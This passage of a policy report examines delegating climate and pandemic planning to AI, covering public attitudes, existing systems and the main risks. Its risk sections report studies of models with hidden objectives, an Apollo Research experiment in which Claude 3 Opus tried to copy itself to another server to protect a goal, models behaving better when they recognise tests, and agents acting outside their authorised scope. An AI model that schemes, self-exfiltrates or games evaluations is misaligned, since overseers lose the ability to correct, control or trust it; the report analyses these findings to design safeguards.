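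Such a test would need about 48 teams, 16 for each of the three kinds of plan, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two kinds as large as the typical variation between teams. Detecting a difference half that size with the same probability would take about 190 teams. The WHO's Exercise Polaris II in April 2026 involved 26 countries and territories and 600 experts over two days, according to allAfrica's *Practicing Today for Tomorrow's Emergencies* (2026). Even if each country or territory were one team, there would be fewer than nine for each kind of plan. Local health departments or hospitals would be more practical as teams.

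None of the studies and exercises above combines all these steps. A close parallel comes from computer science, where Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2024 that expert reviewers who did not know the source rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In 2025 they had 43 researchers carry out a random selection of the ideas, spending over 100 hours on each. Reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing the source. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Newer models may do better, but the result is a strong reason not to stop at step three.

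A role-playing exercise could test only parts of a climate plan. Players could represent the Treasury, carmakers, heating engineers and an opposition party, while the organisers introduce a gas shortage or a lost election. The exercise could reveal that two departments each expect the other to train installers, but it would not show how many households will buy a heat pump in the 2030s.

### Public attitudes by level of delegation

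The public also affects whether a plan works, by voting and by complying or refusing to comply. Surveys give very different impressions of how people feel about AI in government, largely because their questions cover different levels of delegation.

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions and "AI or robots" that decide instead of them. People in both countries were cautious, but more supportive of AI that helps than of AI that decides. Resistance to handing over decisions was especially strong in the UK. The mention of robots may have made that option sound worse.

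The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, offered people finer distinctions in a survey about community decisions. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) describes a survey whose results appear more favourable to AI.

| What the AI would do | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Help people make decisions about local services such as taxes, permits or licences | Almost half prefer this | CleanTechnica |
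| Represent the respondent's arguments | 26.6% would allow it | Collective Intelligence Project |
| Identify common ground that becomes the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% would accept it | Collective Intelligence Project |
| Attend a meeting in the respondent's place | 9.5% would be comfortable | Collective Intelligence Project |
| Decide community matters on people's behalf | 3.7% would most like this | Collective Intelligence Project |

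The question behind the first result was about help from an AI, though CleanTechnica takes the result to mean that people would let an AI set tax policy. CleanTechnica also reports that 37% of respondents thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. This is compatible with the 3.7% in the table, because people can think an AI would decide well and still not want it to decide. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans.

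Only 3.7% wanted AI to decide community matters for them, but only 8.4% wanted a human to do so, so the low figure for AI does not reflect distrust of AI alone. Of the roughly 12% who wanted someone else to decide, nearly a third chose AI. Most people wanted a say themselves, but they already have no direct say over a carbon budget today.

British attitudes also depend on how specific the question is. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports on a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults by the innovation charity Nesta. In it, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there. In social care, 29% supported AI and 34% opposed it. In more detailed discussions held by Nesta, however, 83% felt positive about social workers using a note-taking tool. Because that tool is at the drafting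 level and people had learned what it does, the figure does not show that they would accept an AI system that decides who receives care.

Personal experience of AI may change attitudes towards it less than expected. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human or an algorithmic manager, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*. Having an algorithm as a manager affected workers' job satisfaction and performance, but weeks later it had not changed their views on using AI in public policy, whether their experience had been good or bad. Attitudes may still shift as the technology does, because AI is a "varied and shifting concept", as GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns. Someone who pictured a simple chatbot in one survey may picture an agent that runs a department in the next.

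Answers to questions about permits and note-taking tools are also weak evidence of whether people would accept an AI system's carbon budget for 2042 or its rules for closing schools. But Nesta's survey did ask whether the public sector should consult the public before introducing AI or leave the decision to experts, and 52% of respondents leaned towards consultation and 20% towards experts. For the health service, 80% called consultation essential or important. A government that announced an AI-written pandemic plan without consulting anyone would risk losing public trust before a pandemic began.

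## AI already in use in climate and health planning

No government seems to have adopted a national climate or pandemic plan that an AI system wrote. Officials do use AI for parts of the work, mostly to find and sort information, and a few governments have announced much bigger roles for it. Governments can announce plans without carrying them out, so for each case it matters whether there is a record of what the system did and whether anyone has measured the result.

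### Scanning for outbreaks

The most widespread use in health is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a WHO system that searches thousands of public sources a day for signs of outbreaks. More than 125 countries now use it, according to allAfrica, up from just over 110 when the WHO released version 2.0 in October 2025. EIOS is part of the WHO's Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin. The WHO launched a five-year strategy for the Hub on 12 October 2026. The strategy aims for every country to be able by 2030 to detect and understand a new threat within 24 hours of its appearance (Down To Earth, 2026).

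That target depends on when a threat counts as having appeared. People who catch a new virus often feel well for the first day or more, so doctors and journalists have nothing to notice. To know whether it has met the target, a government will need a starting point it can observe, such as the first patient to seek care.

South Korea's disease control agency has tested how much warning EIOS gives. According to the EIOS newsletter, its staff screened nearly 100,000 media articles from June to October 2023 and found 425 events, most often dengue fever and mpox. They found eight of these events an average of 20 days before the official postings. At the growth rate in the earlier examples, early infections multiply about 400-fold in 20 days, so that much warning could be very valuable. But the eight events were only about 2% of the total, and health officials may have known about some of them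 before anything was posted. A planner judging the system would also need to know how many outbreaks it missed. The test also predates version 2.0, which uses more AI.

Early warning helps only if governments act on it. EIOS picked up a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the UK went into lockdown 12 weeks later. Faster scanning would have shortened that delay by a few days at most.

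EIOS is only at the informing level, but a signal that the software ranks low may never reach an expert, so the people who design the ranking have some influence over what governments respond to. The WHO developed version 2.0 with the European Commission's research centre and a private company, Adappt.ai. At the launch it also introduced a prototype "Decision Support Pandemic Simulator" (WHO, 2025). Such a simulator would be at the recommending level if officials used it to rank possible responses, but a prototype demonstration doesn't show that they do.

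### Choosing whom to test at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece had reopened to tourists but could test only some of them for Covid-19, so it let a reinforcement learning system called Eva choose which arrivals to test. Travellers filled in a form beforehand with details such as where they came from, their age and their sex. Eva used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each group. Every day it assigned most of the available tests to the groups that looked riskiest and some to groups it had little data on, to detect any rise in infections there. It updated its estimates with the new results, which came back within about two days.

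Hamsa Bastani, Kimon Drakopoulos and colleagues, who built Eva, published an evaluation of it in *Nature* in 2021. They estimated that it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. If 0.2% of arrivals were infected, 10,000 random tests would find about 20 cases, and 10,000 tests targeted by Eva would find about 37. Compared with rules based on the case rates that countries reported, Eva found roughly 1.25 to 1.45 times as many. The estimates come from the system's own records, not from a separate trial, but they are still much better evidence than most governments have published about their AI systems.

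Eva worked at the deciding level, because it chose which travellers to test without an official approving each choice. The task suited a program unusually well because the goal was easy to measure, a wrong choice wasted only one test or missed one case, and feedback from the tests let Eva correct its estimates within days. A program that chose where to build laboratories for the 2040s would get almost no such feedback.

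### A contest to prescribe restrictions

The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge was a competition to write programs that choose Covid-19 restrictions for countries and regions, with prizes worth $500,000. XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs prize competitions, and the technology company Cognizant held it from November 2020 to March 2021. Teams first wrote programs to predict cases in more than 200 countries and regions. The finalists then wrote programs that produced up to ten plans for each place. Each plan set the strictness of 12 measures, such as closing schools or requiring masks. The goal was to limit both cases and the social and economic harm from the restrictions.

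The programs made recommendations, offering ten plans and leaving politicians to choose between health and cost. But the organisers supplied the cost of each measure in each region. In a real government, ministers would have argued over those costs before any program could use them. To score the plans, the organisers used their own program to predict the resulting cases, so a high score showed only that a plan worked in their model.

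A team from the Valencia region of Spain, led by the computer scientist Nuria Oliver, won first place, and a team from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia came second. The Valencian researchers had been advising their regional government since March 2020, supplying forecasts and data on people's movements. The government was using data science, but this is different from following a program's prescriptions. No published account of the contest seems to describe a government that adopted one of the prescribed plans.

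Timing may partly explain this. By March 2021 governments had their own advisers and vaccination was under way, so ministers had little reason to switch to an untested program. To have such a tool ready for the next pandemic, governments would have to test it and agree on the costs of each measure beforehand.

### Vaccines and advice for elected officials

In 2022 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, agreed to pay a subsidiary of the Japanese company NEC up to $4.8 million to design a vaccine against a broad group of coronaviruses. NEC's AI software would help choose which parts of the viruses the vaccine should target. Unlike a pandemic strategy, such choices can be tested in stages, first in the laboratory, then in animals and finally in people. A bad suggestion from the software should therefore fail long before it reaches the public.

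AI design also speeds up only part of CEPI's work. allAfrica's *Nigeria*, a post on CEPI's strategy for 2027 onward, describes a goal of developing vaccines within 100 days of a dangerous virus being identified. To meet this goal, CEPI also wants access to factories that can make one to two billion doses, and networks of scientists and regulators ready to start at once. When CEPI launched the strategy in February 2026, with an announcement that does not mention AI, it had $1.1 billion of the $3.6 billion needed.

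Campbell and colleagues propose a six-phase framework for officials who run an emergency response, from defining the problem to evaluating the AI system after the emergency. They want AI to support elected officials, who would still make the decisions because they hold the legal powers and answer politically for the outcome. Health agencies would report a system's accuracy separately for groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people, and the system would have to meet a minimum standard for each group. Advisory boards of people from marginalised communities would have real power over how agencies use the system.

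A strong argument for checking health planning programs comes from a commercial one that American health providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. It used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The same could happen in a pandemic if a program sent vaccines to districts where health spending was high.

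Campbell and colleagues warn that earlier digital health projects often had weak effects because agencies lacked trained staff or good data. They argue for their framework but don't test whether agencies that follow it make better decisions. Its six phases and advisory board could slow officials down during an outbreak, so an agency would have to do most of this work in advance.

### Climate services and climate documents

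Climate agencies mainly use AI to help people adapt to the weather of the next few days or weeks. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its conventional ones in February 2025. That summer, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts correctly predicted that the monsoon would stall on its way north, a warning that lets farmers delay sowing and avoid losing seed. Such forecasts don't look far enough ahead to help a ministry decide where to build reservoirs for the 2050s.

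Officials and researchers also use AI to sort documents. allAfrica (2026) reports that a United Nations University team analysed 1,600 documents on disaster risk to identify where countries need help with losses from climate change and where expertise already exists. In Britain, the government reported in 2025 that its Consult tool had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. Experts then spent about 22 hours checking the results. Even with the checks, this is far faster than reading every response and could let a department consult more people about a climate plan.

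The use of AI in drafting is much harder to document because the text does not show how it was written. At the UN's COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, negotiators received a rambling first draft of the main agreement. The Irish Times ran it through four AI detectors. One rated it 87% AI-written, another 23%, and two classified it as human-written. Unless governments disclose how they use AI, outsiders cannot reliably tell how much of a climate plan a language model drafted.

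Companies at the same conference offered tools that could influence the negotiations more directly. One assesses how strong the language is in each country's submission and groups countries by where they agree. The Irish Times points out that such a tool could nudge countries into alliances. Small delegations have the most to gain from it because they can't read every document, but for the same reason they would struggle to check whether it got an ally's position wrong.

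### The Antalya pledge

Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, launched a pledge on AI and the climate at COP31 on 16 November. It deals mostly with AI's own environmental impact. Signatories promise to use cleaner energy for data centres, buy and manage AI responsibly, and support efforts to measure its environmental effects. They also promise to support AI for climate action, especially in developing countries. The pledge contains no rules on how far a government may delegate climate planning to AI.

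By the morning of the launch, Turkey and the ITU had collected 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments for the COP31 AI pledge. The Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech* (2026) gives a later count of 90 endorsements, only nine of them from countries: South Korea and eight small ones. The Chinese company Alibaba was the only large technology firm to sign. Head Topics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency* reports that the United States, China and the European Union were all absent. A business association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta signed, but its signature does not commit those companies. The pledge stays open until the next conference at the end of 2027, so the list may grow.

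COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* is not binding, and its signatories affirm that its objectives "create no new obligations". Governments can choose further commitments from an annex, but these are also voluntary and mostly gradual, such as progressively asking AI providers to disclose their energy use. The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026) reports that companies and other non-state signatories must choose at least one commitment.

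ITU (2026) promises to track progress every year until 2030, "ensuring accountability and momentum". Public tracking could embarrass a company that does nothing, but it is not full accountability, because no body can impose consequences on a signatory that breaks its promise. Campaigners at Beyond Fossil Fuels, an alliance of environmental groups, object that the pledge offers no evidence that AI benefits climate action and risks making business as usual look green. Supporters of the pledge can reply that binding limits require common methods of measurement first, and that a voluntary agreement is a quick way to start developing those methods.

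### Guidance on climate information

At COP31, the United Nations, its agency UNESCO and Brazil launched separate guidance that is more relevant to planning, though like the pledge it has no legal force. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reports that they urge states to include the integrity of information in their climate plans and national AI strategies. According to Head Topics, they also ask governments to assess how reliable AI systems are on climate questions and to keep human oversight of climate services, early warnings and public communication.

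Under the guidance, AI companies should show their sources, disclose uncertainty and put accuracy ahead of agreeing with users. UNESCO and University College London found that chatbots sometimes abandon established climate facts when a user challenges them, and that their accuracy varies between languages. If a minister says an AI system's estimate of heat pump costs is far too high, and the system lowers it just because she objected, she may take the new figure as independent support for her view. A department could test for this before using a system by challenging its correct answers and counting how often it changes them.

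### AI in lawmaking and in cabinet

The most ambitious announcements about AI concern general government, which affects climate and pandemic planning through laws and public contracts. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a new office that would use AI to help write and amend laws. Its AI system would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, and regularly suggest changes. The government expected it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%.

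In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. The cabinet system would be at the recommending level. The lawmaking system would be at the drafting level, or at the recommending level when it proposes changes nobody asked for. There seems to be no public record of what the cabinet system advised on a particular decision or whether ministers followed it, so outsiders can't tell whether ministers rely on it.

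Faster lawmaking could make a long-term plan easier to revise, but it could also make the plan less credible. If a system regularly proposes amendments and the government can pass them quickly, the steelmaker in the earlier example has less reason to trust the carbon price and build its cleaner furnace. A government could reduce this problem by limiting the system to changes that the plan's triggers require.

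In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as the minister for public procurement. He said that decisions on public tenders would move to Diella step by step and become completely free of corruption. Diella had started in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website, where it had helped issue about 36,600 documents.

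Diella, the virtual minister, has only been documented doing help-desk work, although its announced role is to make decisions. The decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running it, so a person is still formally accountable. The government did not explain what human oversight there would be, and there seems to be no published account of Diella deciding a tender without people.

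The argument for using AI in public tenders is that a program does not take bribes or favour relatives' firms. But people still write the requirements for a tender, choose the data and maintain the software. In December 2025, the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella were under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations did not concern Diella's decisions, but they show why replacing the official who signs a contract may not remove corruption from the rest of the process.

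### Where use stops

| Case | Level | What people have documented | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIOS | Informing | Routine use in more than 125 countries | National assessments, such as South Korea's |
| Monsoon forecasts in India | Informing | Messages to about 38 million farmers in 2025 | A correct forecast of that year's stall |
| Consult | Informing | Sorting of responses to a water review | Expert checks of its output |
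| Emirati lawmaking system | Drafting and recommending | Cabinet approval of the new office | None found |
| XPRIZE programs | Recommending | A contest, with no known adoption | Scores in a simulator |
| Emirati cabinet system | Recommending | Announcement of its role from January 2026 | None found |
| Diella | Deciding (announced) | Help with online services | None found for tenders |
| Eva | Deciding | Use at the Greek border in 2020 | Published estimate by its developers |

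In these cases, the well-documented use of AI for planning is mostly limited to providing information. Drafting is probably common, since any official with access to a language model can use it for that, but few governments disclose it. AI recommendations appear in contests, prototypes and announcements, but there is little evidence of what officials did with them. Eva is the clear exception because it made thousands of small decisions within limits that officials had set. None of the systems had the authority to set a national emissions target or close a country's schools.

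The lack of a published evaluation is not evidence that a government's system worked or that it failed. A health agency may keep a good internal assessment confidential, and a cabinet may have quietly stopped using a system it launched with a press conference. Publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because governments advertise new projects more than ordinary ones and seldom announce that they have abandoned one.

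In 2026, AI agents run by their own developers acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems, so a government can't assume that an AI planner given access to such systems to carry out its plans will stay within its instructions. If a health department lets an AI planner order test kits, the spending cap should be in the payment system, where the planner can't change it.

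## The risks of delegating the planning, argument by argument

A spending cap stops an AI planner from overspending, but it doesn't help if the plan has the wrong aims or if nobody can change it later. Critics raise seven main objections of this kind. All seven also apply to some degree to plans that civil servants or consultants write, so the weight of each objection depends on how much worse an AI system would make the problem.

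### Hidden goals

The argument has three premises:

1. A plan for decades depends on value judgments, such as the discount rate or how much schooling to give up to prevent a death.
2. Whoever sets an AI planner's objective makes those judgments for everyone the plan affects.
3. Few people can inspect the objective.

If all three are true, a few developers or officials settle political questions without having to defend their answers. The need for value judgments is hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on whether outsiders can inspect the objective. They can in GCAM-Gym, the test for programs that set carbon prices, because the reward is one line of arithmetic. Any reader can see that it has no term for meeting the 2°C limit. A language model's developers shape its goals through many rounds of training, and the result is spread over billions of numbers, with no equivalent line to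 inspect.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and they found the objective within three days. The fourth team could only question the model, and it failed. A department that rents a model over the internet would have about the same access as the fourth team.

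The best reply is that officials can measure a planner's priorities without reading its objective. In the hypothetical school closure that loses 30,000 pupil-days for each death prevented, a department could vary that figure from 10,000 to 60,000 in steps of 10,000 and note where the planner's recommendation changes. If it recommends closure at 20,000 but not at 30,000, ministers know roughly how much lost schooling it accepts to prevent one death and can compare that with their own view. The test reveals only the trade-offs that somebody thinks to include, and a language model may answer differently when the wording changes. The safeguard is for ministers to publish the weight they want each outcome to have, give those weights to the planner as fixed inputs, and let an outside auditor examine the model's internals.

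### Lock-in

Once a government adopts a plan, firms build power stations to fit it, departments sign contracts, and officials learn its routines. Each of these makes switching plans more expensive, until even a much better plan isn't worth adopting.

Suppose electricity from a new gas plant costs £80 per megawatt-hour, of which £45 is fuel and running costs, and wind power with storage costs £60. Wind is £20 cheaper before the gas plant is built, but afterwards the other £35 is spent whatever the owner does, so running the plant is £15 cheaper than replacing it with wind. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues calculated that the world's existing energy infrastructure would emit about 658 billion tonnes of CO2 if it ran for its usual lifetime. That was more than the world could still emit and have a fair chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

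Demand from AI is adding to this stock. *As gas plants rise to power AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that this demand has set off the biggest construction boom ever in gas-fired power plants, and that utilities are keeping old coal plants open past their planned retirement. According to S&P Global's *AI's power boom tests Big Tech's net-zero promises* (2026), two-thirds of the 30 largest American electric utilities have fallen behind on, delayed or dropped their climate goals. Many of the new plants will remain even if AI's electricity demand turns out to be lower than forecast.

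Human planners caused all of this, so the argument depends on the doubtful premise that an AI planner would make lock-in worse. Software contracts give some reason to believe that premise. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud computing customers change supplier in a year. A department whose data, models and staff training all fit one company's planner could find it just as hard to switch.

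Supporters can reply that AI makes planning cheaper, so a government can revise its plan more often. But revising the plan does not make it cheaper to abandon a power station that has already been built. A government could require every plan to state the cost of abandoning each large investment after 5, 10 and 20 years. It could also keep its data in open formats and have a rival system redo the analysis at every review.

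### Loss of skill

Officials learn to judge plans partly by writing them. If an AI system writes the plans, officials get less practice, and after some years nobody in the agency may be able to recognise a bad one. Automation bias would then be harder to correct, because even a careful reader wouldn't know what to check.

Some of the best evidence that experienced people lose skills this way comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patients may explain part of the fall. Loss of skill could go unnoticed for longer in planning, because a doctor may do several examinations a day, while 15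 years passed between Britain's last two pandemic strategies.

Many agencies are losing skilled staff anyway. The health policy site Think Global Health reports that the WHO has a $2.5 billion shortfall and is cutting staff and delaying surveillance. An agency in that position may have to choose between an AI system's plan and no plan. AI could also train people by generating practice outbreaks for them to manage.

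Planning agencies could adapt a safeguard from aviation. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried about overreliance on automation. A planning agency could likewise write one chapter of each plan without AI. It could also plant 20 errors in an AI draft every year and count how many its staff find. If the count fell from 12 one year to 7 the next, the agency would have an early warning that its staff may be losing the skill to check AI drafts.

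### Shared error

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied what they called algorithmic monoculture. In their model, employers who all rank applicants with the same algorithm can make worse hires overall than employers who judge separately, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's own judgment. This is because employers who share an algorithm lose the second opinions that separate judgments provide.

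The argument applies to governments only if many of them will use the same model or very similar ones, the model will sometimes be wrong about something important, and failing together is worse than failing separately. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of neglecting the type of pathogen that causes the next pandemic. If their mistakes are independent, there is only a 0.16% chance that five or more neglect it, so the unprepared countries can usually get tests and staff from the others. If all ten use one model that has a 5% chance of the same mistake, each country is less likely to make it, but there is a 5% chance that all ten make it at once and none can help the others. In climate planning, countries that fail together could all be bidding for the same scarce equipment when they try to catch up.

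The most doubtful premise is that governments would use similar models, since they could buy from competing companies. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Buying from different companies therefore provides some independence, but much less than if each company's models made errors independently.

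Human experts also make mistakes together, as the projections of solar costs showed. A shared model has one advantage, because when one government finds a mistake, the developer can correct it for everybody. To benefit from this, governments would need to publish the mistakes they find. They would also need to check important results with a simulator from a different team, and probably with people who had not seen the AI's answer.

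### The supplier's interest in energy policy

AI companies need a lot of electricity quickly, and national energy plans affect its price and how soon a data centre can connect to the grid. If a company can also influence what its model recommends, a government that buys a climate plan from that company has an adviser with a conflict of interest.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, updated its figures for data centres twice in 2026. The April figures below come from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* gives the electricity figures from the November outlook, and Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* gives the emissions figures.

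| Measure for all data centres | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use in 2030 (485 TWh in 2025) | 950 TWh | 1,000 TWh |
| Role of AI in the growth | Use by AI-focused centres triples | About 75% of the increase |
| Emissions | Double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035 | Up 70% by 2030 |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, and 950 TWh would be about 3% of the world's electricity use. Mint reports that by 2030, gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States and coal about half in China, while renewables should supply nearly 70% of the electricity for data centres in the European Union.

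Some companies that might sell planning systems are also arranging their own power supply. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) describes around 60 planned data centres that would generate a combined 97 gigawatts on site, mostly from gas. AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 gigawatts of such power. Many of these plants may never open. In April the IEA expected on-site gas to supply data centres with only 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

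The industry also lobbies. *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026) reports that the number of American groups lobbying on data centres doubled in a year. KPBS's *The data center backlash is here* (2026) reports that Amazon spent more than $500,000 in California in the first half of 2026 lobbying on about 33 bills, several of them on data centres. Anthropic spent nearly $90,000 on lobbying there, but told reporters that it does not support or oppose any specific bill.

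None of this shows that the maker's interest affects the model's advice, and that is the weakest step in the argument. No published study seems to have found that a language model biased an energy plan in its maker's favour. The closest case is probably Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI said the model did this to align its answers with the company's views, and changed the model's instructions. If that explanation is right, a model can favour its maker without being told to.

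Data centres are also a small part of a climate plan. The IEA puts their emissions in 2035 at about 2% of the electricity sector's total. It estimates that if companies overcome barriers such as a lack of digital skills, well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, more than three times 1,000 TWh. The interests of data centre companies don't always favour fossil fuels either. According to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), contracts for renewable power cover nearly half the electricity that commercial data centres use.

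The conflict is therefore most serious in a few chapters, such as those on grid connections and on who pays for new power lines. A government could have people write those chapters, or use a system whose supplier doesn't build data centres. It could also test the planner for favouritism by asking it about an AI data centre and an aluminium smelter that need the same amount of electricity, then comparing its advice on price and priority.

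### A planner with the wrong goal

The supplier's interest is at least known, but a capable AI system might also pursue a goal that neither its developer nor its users intended. It could behave well when it recognises that it is being tested, then write a plan that serves that goal. The damage from a thirty-year plan might not show for many years.

In one of their 2024 experiments, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, told models to speed up the adoption of renewable energy at all costs. The models then found planted documents saying that the operator would replace them with a system built to maximize profit. In some runs, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tried to copy itself to another server. This shows that the model could scheme to protect a goal, but the experimenters had supplied that goal and told the model to put it above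 everything else. The experiment is weaker evidence that a model would acquire such a goal by itself, which is the premise most in dispute.

The premise that a long plan hides the problem has better support. Suppose a planner shades its advice so that emissions fall by one percentage point less each year than they could. Weather and the economy typically move each year's change by three points in either direction, independently of other years. With the standards used earlier for testing a forecaster (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection), the number of years needed is

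n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 3/1]² ≈ 56

Even that assumes auditors know how fast emissions would have fallen under honest advice.

Developers can reply that training reduces such behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a special form of training cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, so part of the improvement may have come from better behaviour under observation. A more basic reply is that a planner at the drafting level can do harm only through people who accept its advice, so it is useful to check the reasons for each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The planner should also not be able to alter the data that auditors use to judge it, or control whether a government replaces it.

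### Erosion of self-government

Even a planner with the right goal might be bad for democracy. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher starts from what makes a public decision legitimate:

1. A decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in making it and can understand the reasons for it.
2. Governments will rely more on algorithms because they make better decisions than people in some areas.
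3. People will find it harder to take part in those decisions or understand them.

Public decisions could then become more accurate but less legitimate. Danaher doubts that refusing to use the algorithms would work, because people would have to give up the better decisions. He also doubts the usual compromises, such as adding a human reviewer, who restores little legitimacy if she can't follow the system's reasoning.

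*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower process that requires no faulty system or single bad decision. Governments respond to citizens partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over more of this work, governments depend on citizens less, and votes and protests have less influence. Culture and the economy could change in the same way, and each change could speed up the others. For instance, if ministries no longer needed human planners, a government could ignore their objections, and nobody else might know enough to object.

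The idea that governments listen because they need people is plausible but hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues liken the danger to the situation in states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for oil to weaken democracy.

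AI could also give citizens more influence over a plan. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write statements of common ground for small groups in Britain who disagreed about policy. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. A government could use such a tool to consult far more people about a carbon budget than currently read the consultation documents.

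Danaher's worry is less serious while elected politicians still set the goals and can refuse the plan, as they can refuse advice from any independent body. But they may stop using that power, so a law could make the AI system's role expire every five years unless parliament votes to renew it. Somebody would have to defend the arrangement in public each time it came up for renewal.

### The case for delegating

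The first argument for AI planning is that delay does harm. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by 0.45°C. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so each extra year at that rate adds almost 0.02°C. In epidemics, delay kills people directly. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries in their first year if those countries had met the target of vaccinating 20% of people by the end of 2021.

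People have also planned badly. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board is an independent body that the WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018 to track how ready the world is for health crises. In May 2026 it reviewed ten years of international health emergencies and concluded that the world is not safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago (*The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, 2026). Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the low-income countries affected, compared with 17 months for Covid-19 vaccines. Development assistance had fallen to its lowest level since 2009. Rai, in *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*, reports the Board's observation that governments tend to invest right after a crisis and then lose interest. Before a UN meeting on pandemics in September, Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders,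 Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, found that many leaders still had little interest in protecting the world against the next pandemic.

The climate record is mixed. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* reports that renewables should generate half the world's electricity by 2035, but that emissions will be far too high to meet the 1.5°C goal. In the IEA's outlook from the previous year, warming passed 1.5°C in every scenario, even those with rapid cuts, according to Down To Earth's *World Energy Outlook 2025*.

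Better plans would not have prevented all of these failures. Rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccines, and a better plan in a poor country's health ministry would not have changed that. The Board's co-chair, Kolinda Grabar-Kitarović, said that "the world does not lack solutions" and blamed a lack of trust and fairness. AI would help most where the obstacle was analysis, as when British officials failed to ask what would happen if the next pandemic wasn't influenza, and much less where ministers understood the options and chose to spend the money elsewhere.

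Poorer states have a stronger case for delegating. A small health or energy ministry may have nobody who can run a compartmental model or an integrated assessment model, so without an AI draft it may have to rely on a foreign consultant's plan or one copied from another country. Pandemic monitoring also needs more capacity. The Independent Panel's *A World Safer* (2026) calls the present system too fragmented and full of gaps, and lists AI among the tools that could help. CIDRAP's *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics* describes a proposed observatory that would combine health, economic and environmental data so that leaders could see risks in nearly real time. The World Economic Forum (2026) goes further, describing agents that plan and act with minimal supervision and supporting two shared global platforms for preparedness. Shared platforms would spread the cost,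 but they would also increase the risk that many countries make the same error, and leave poorer users with little control over the objective.

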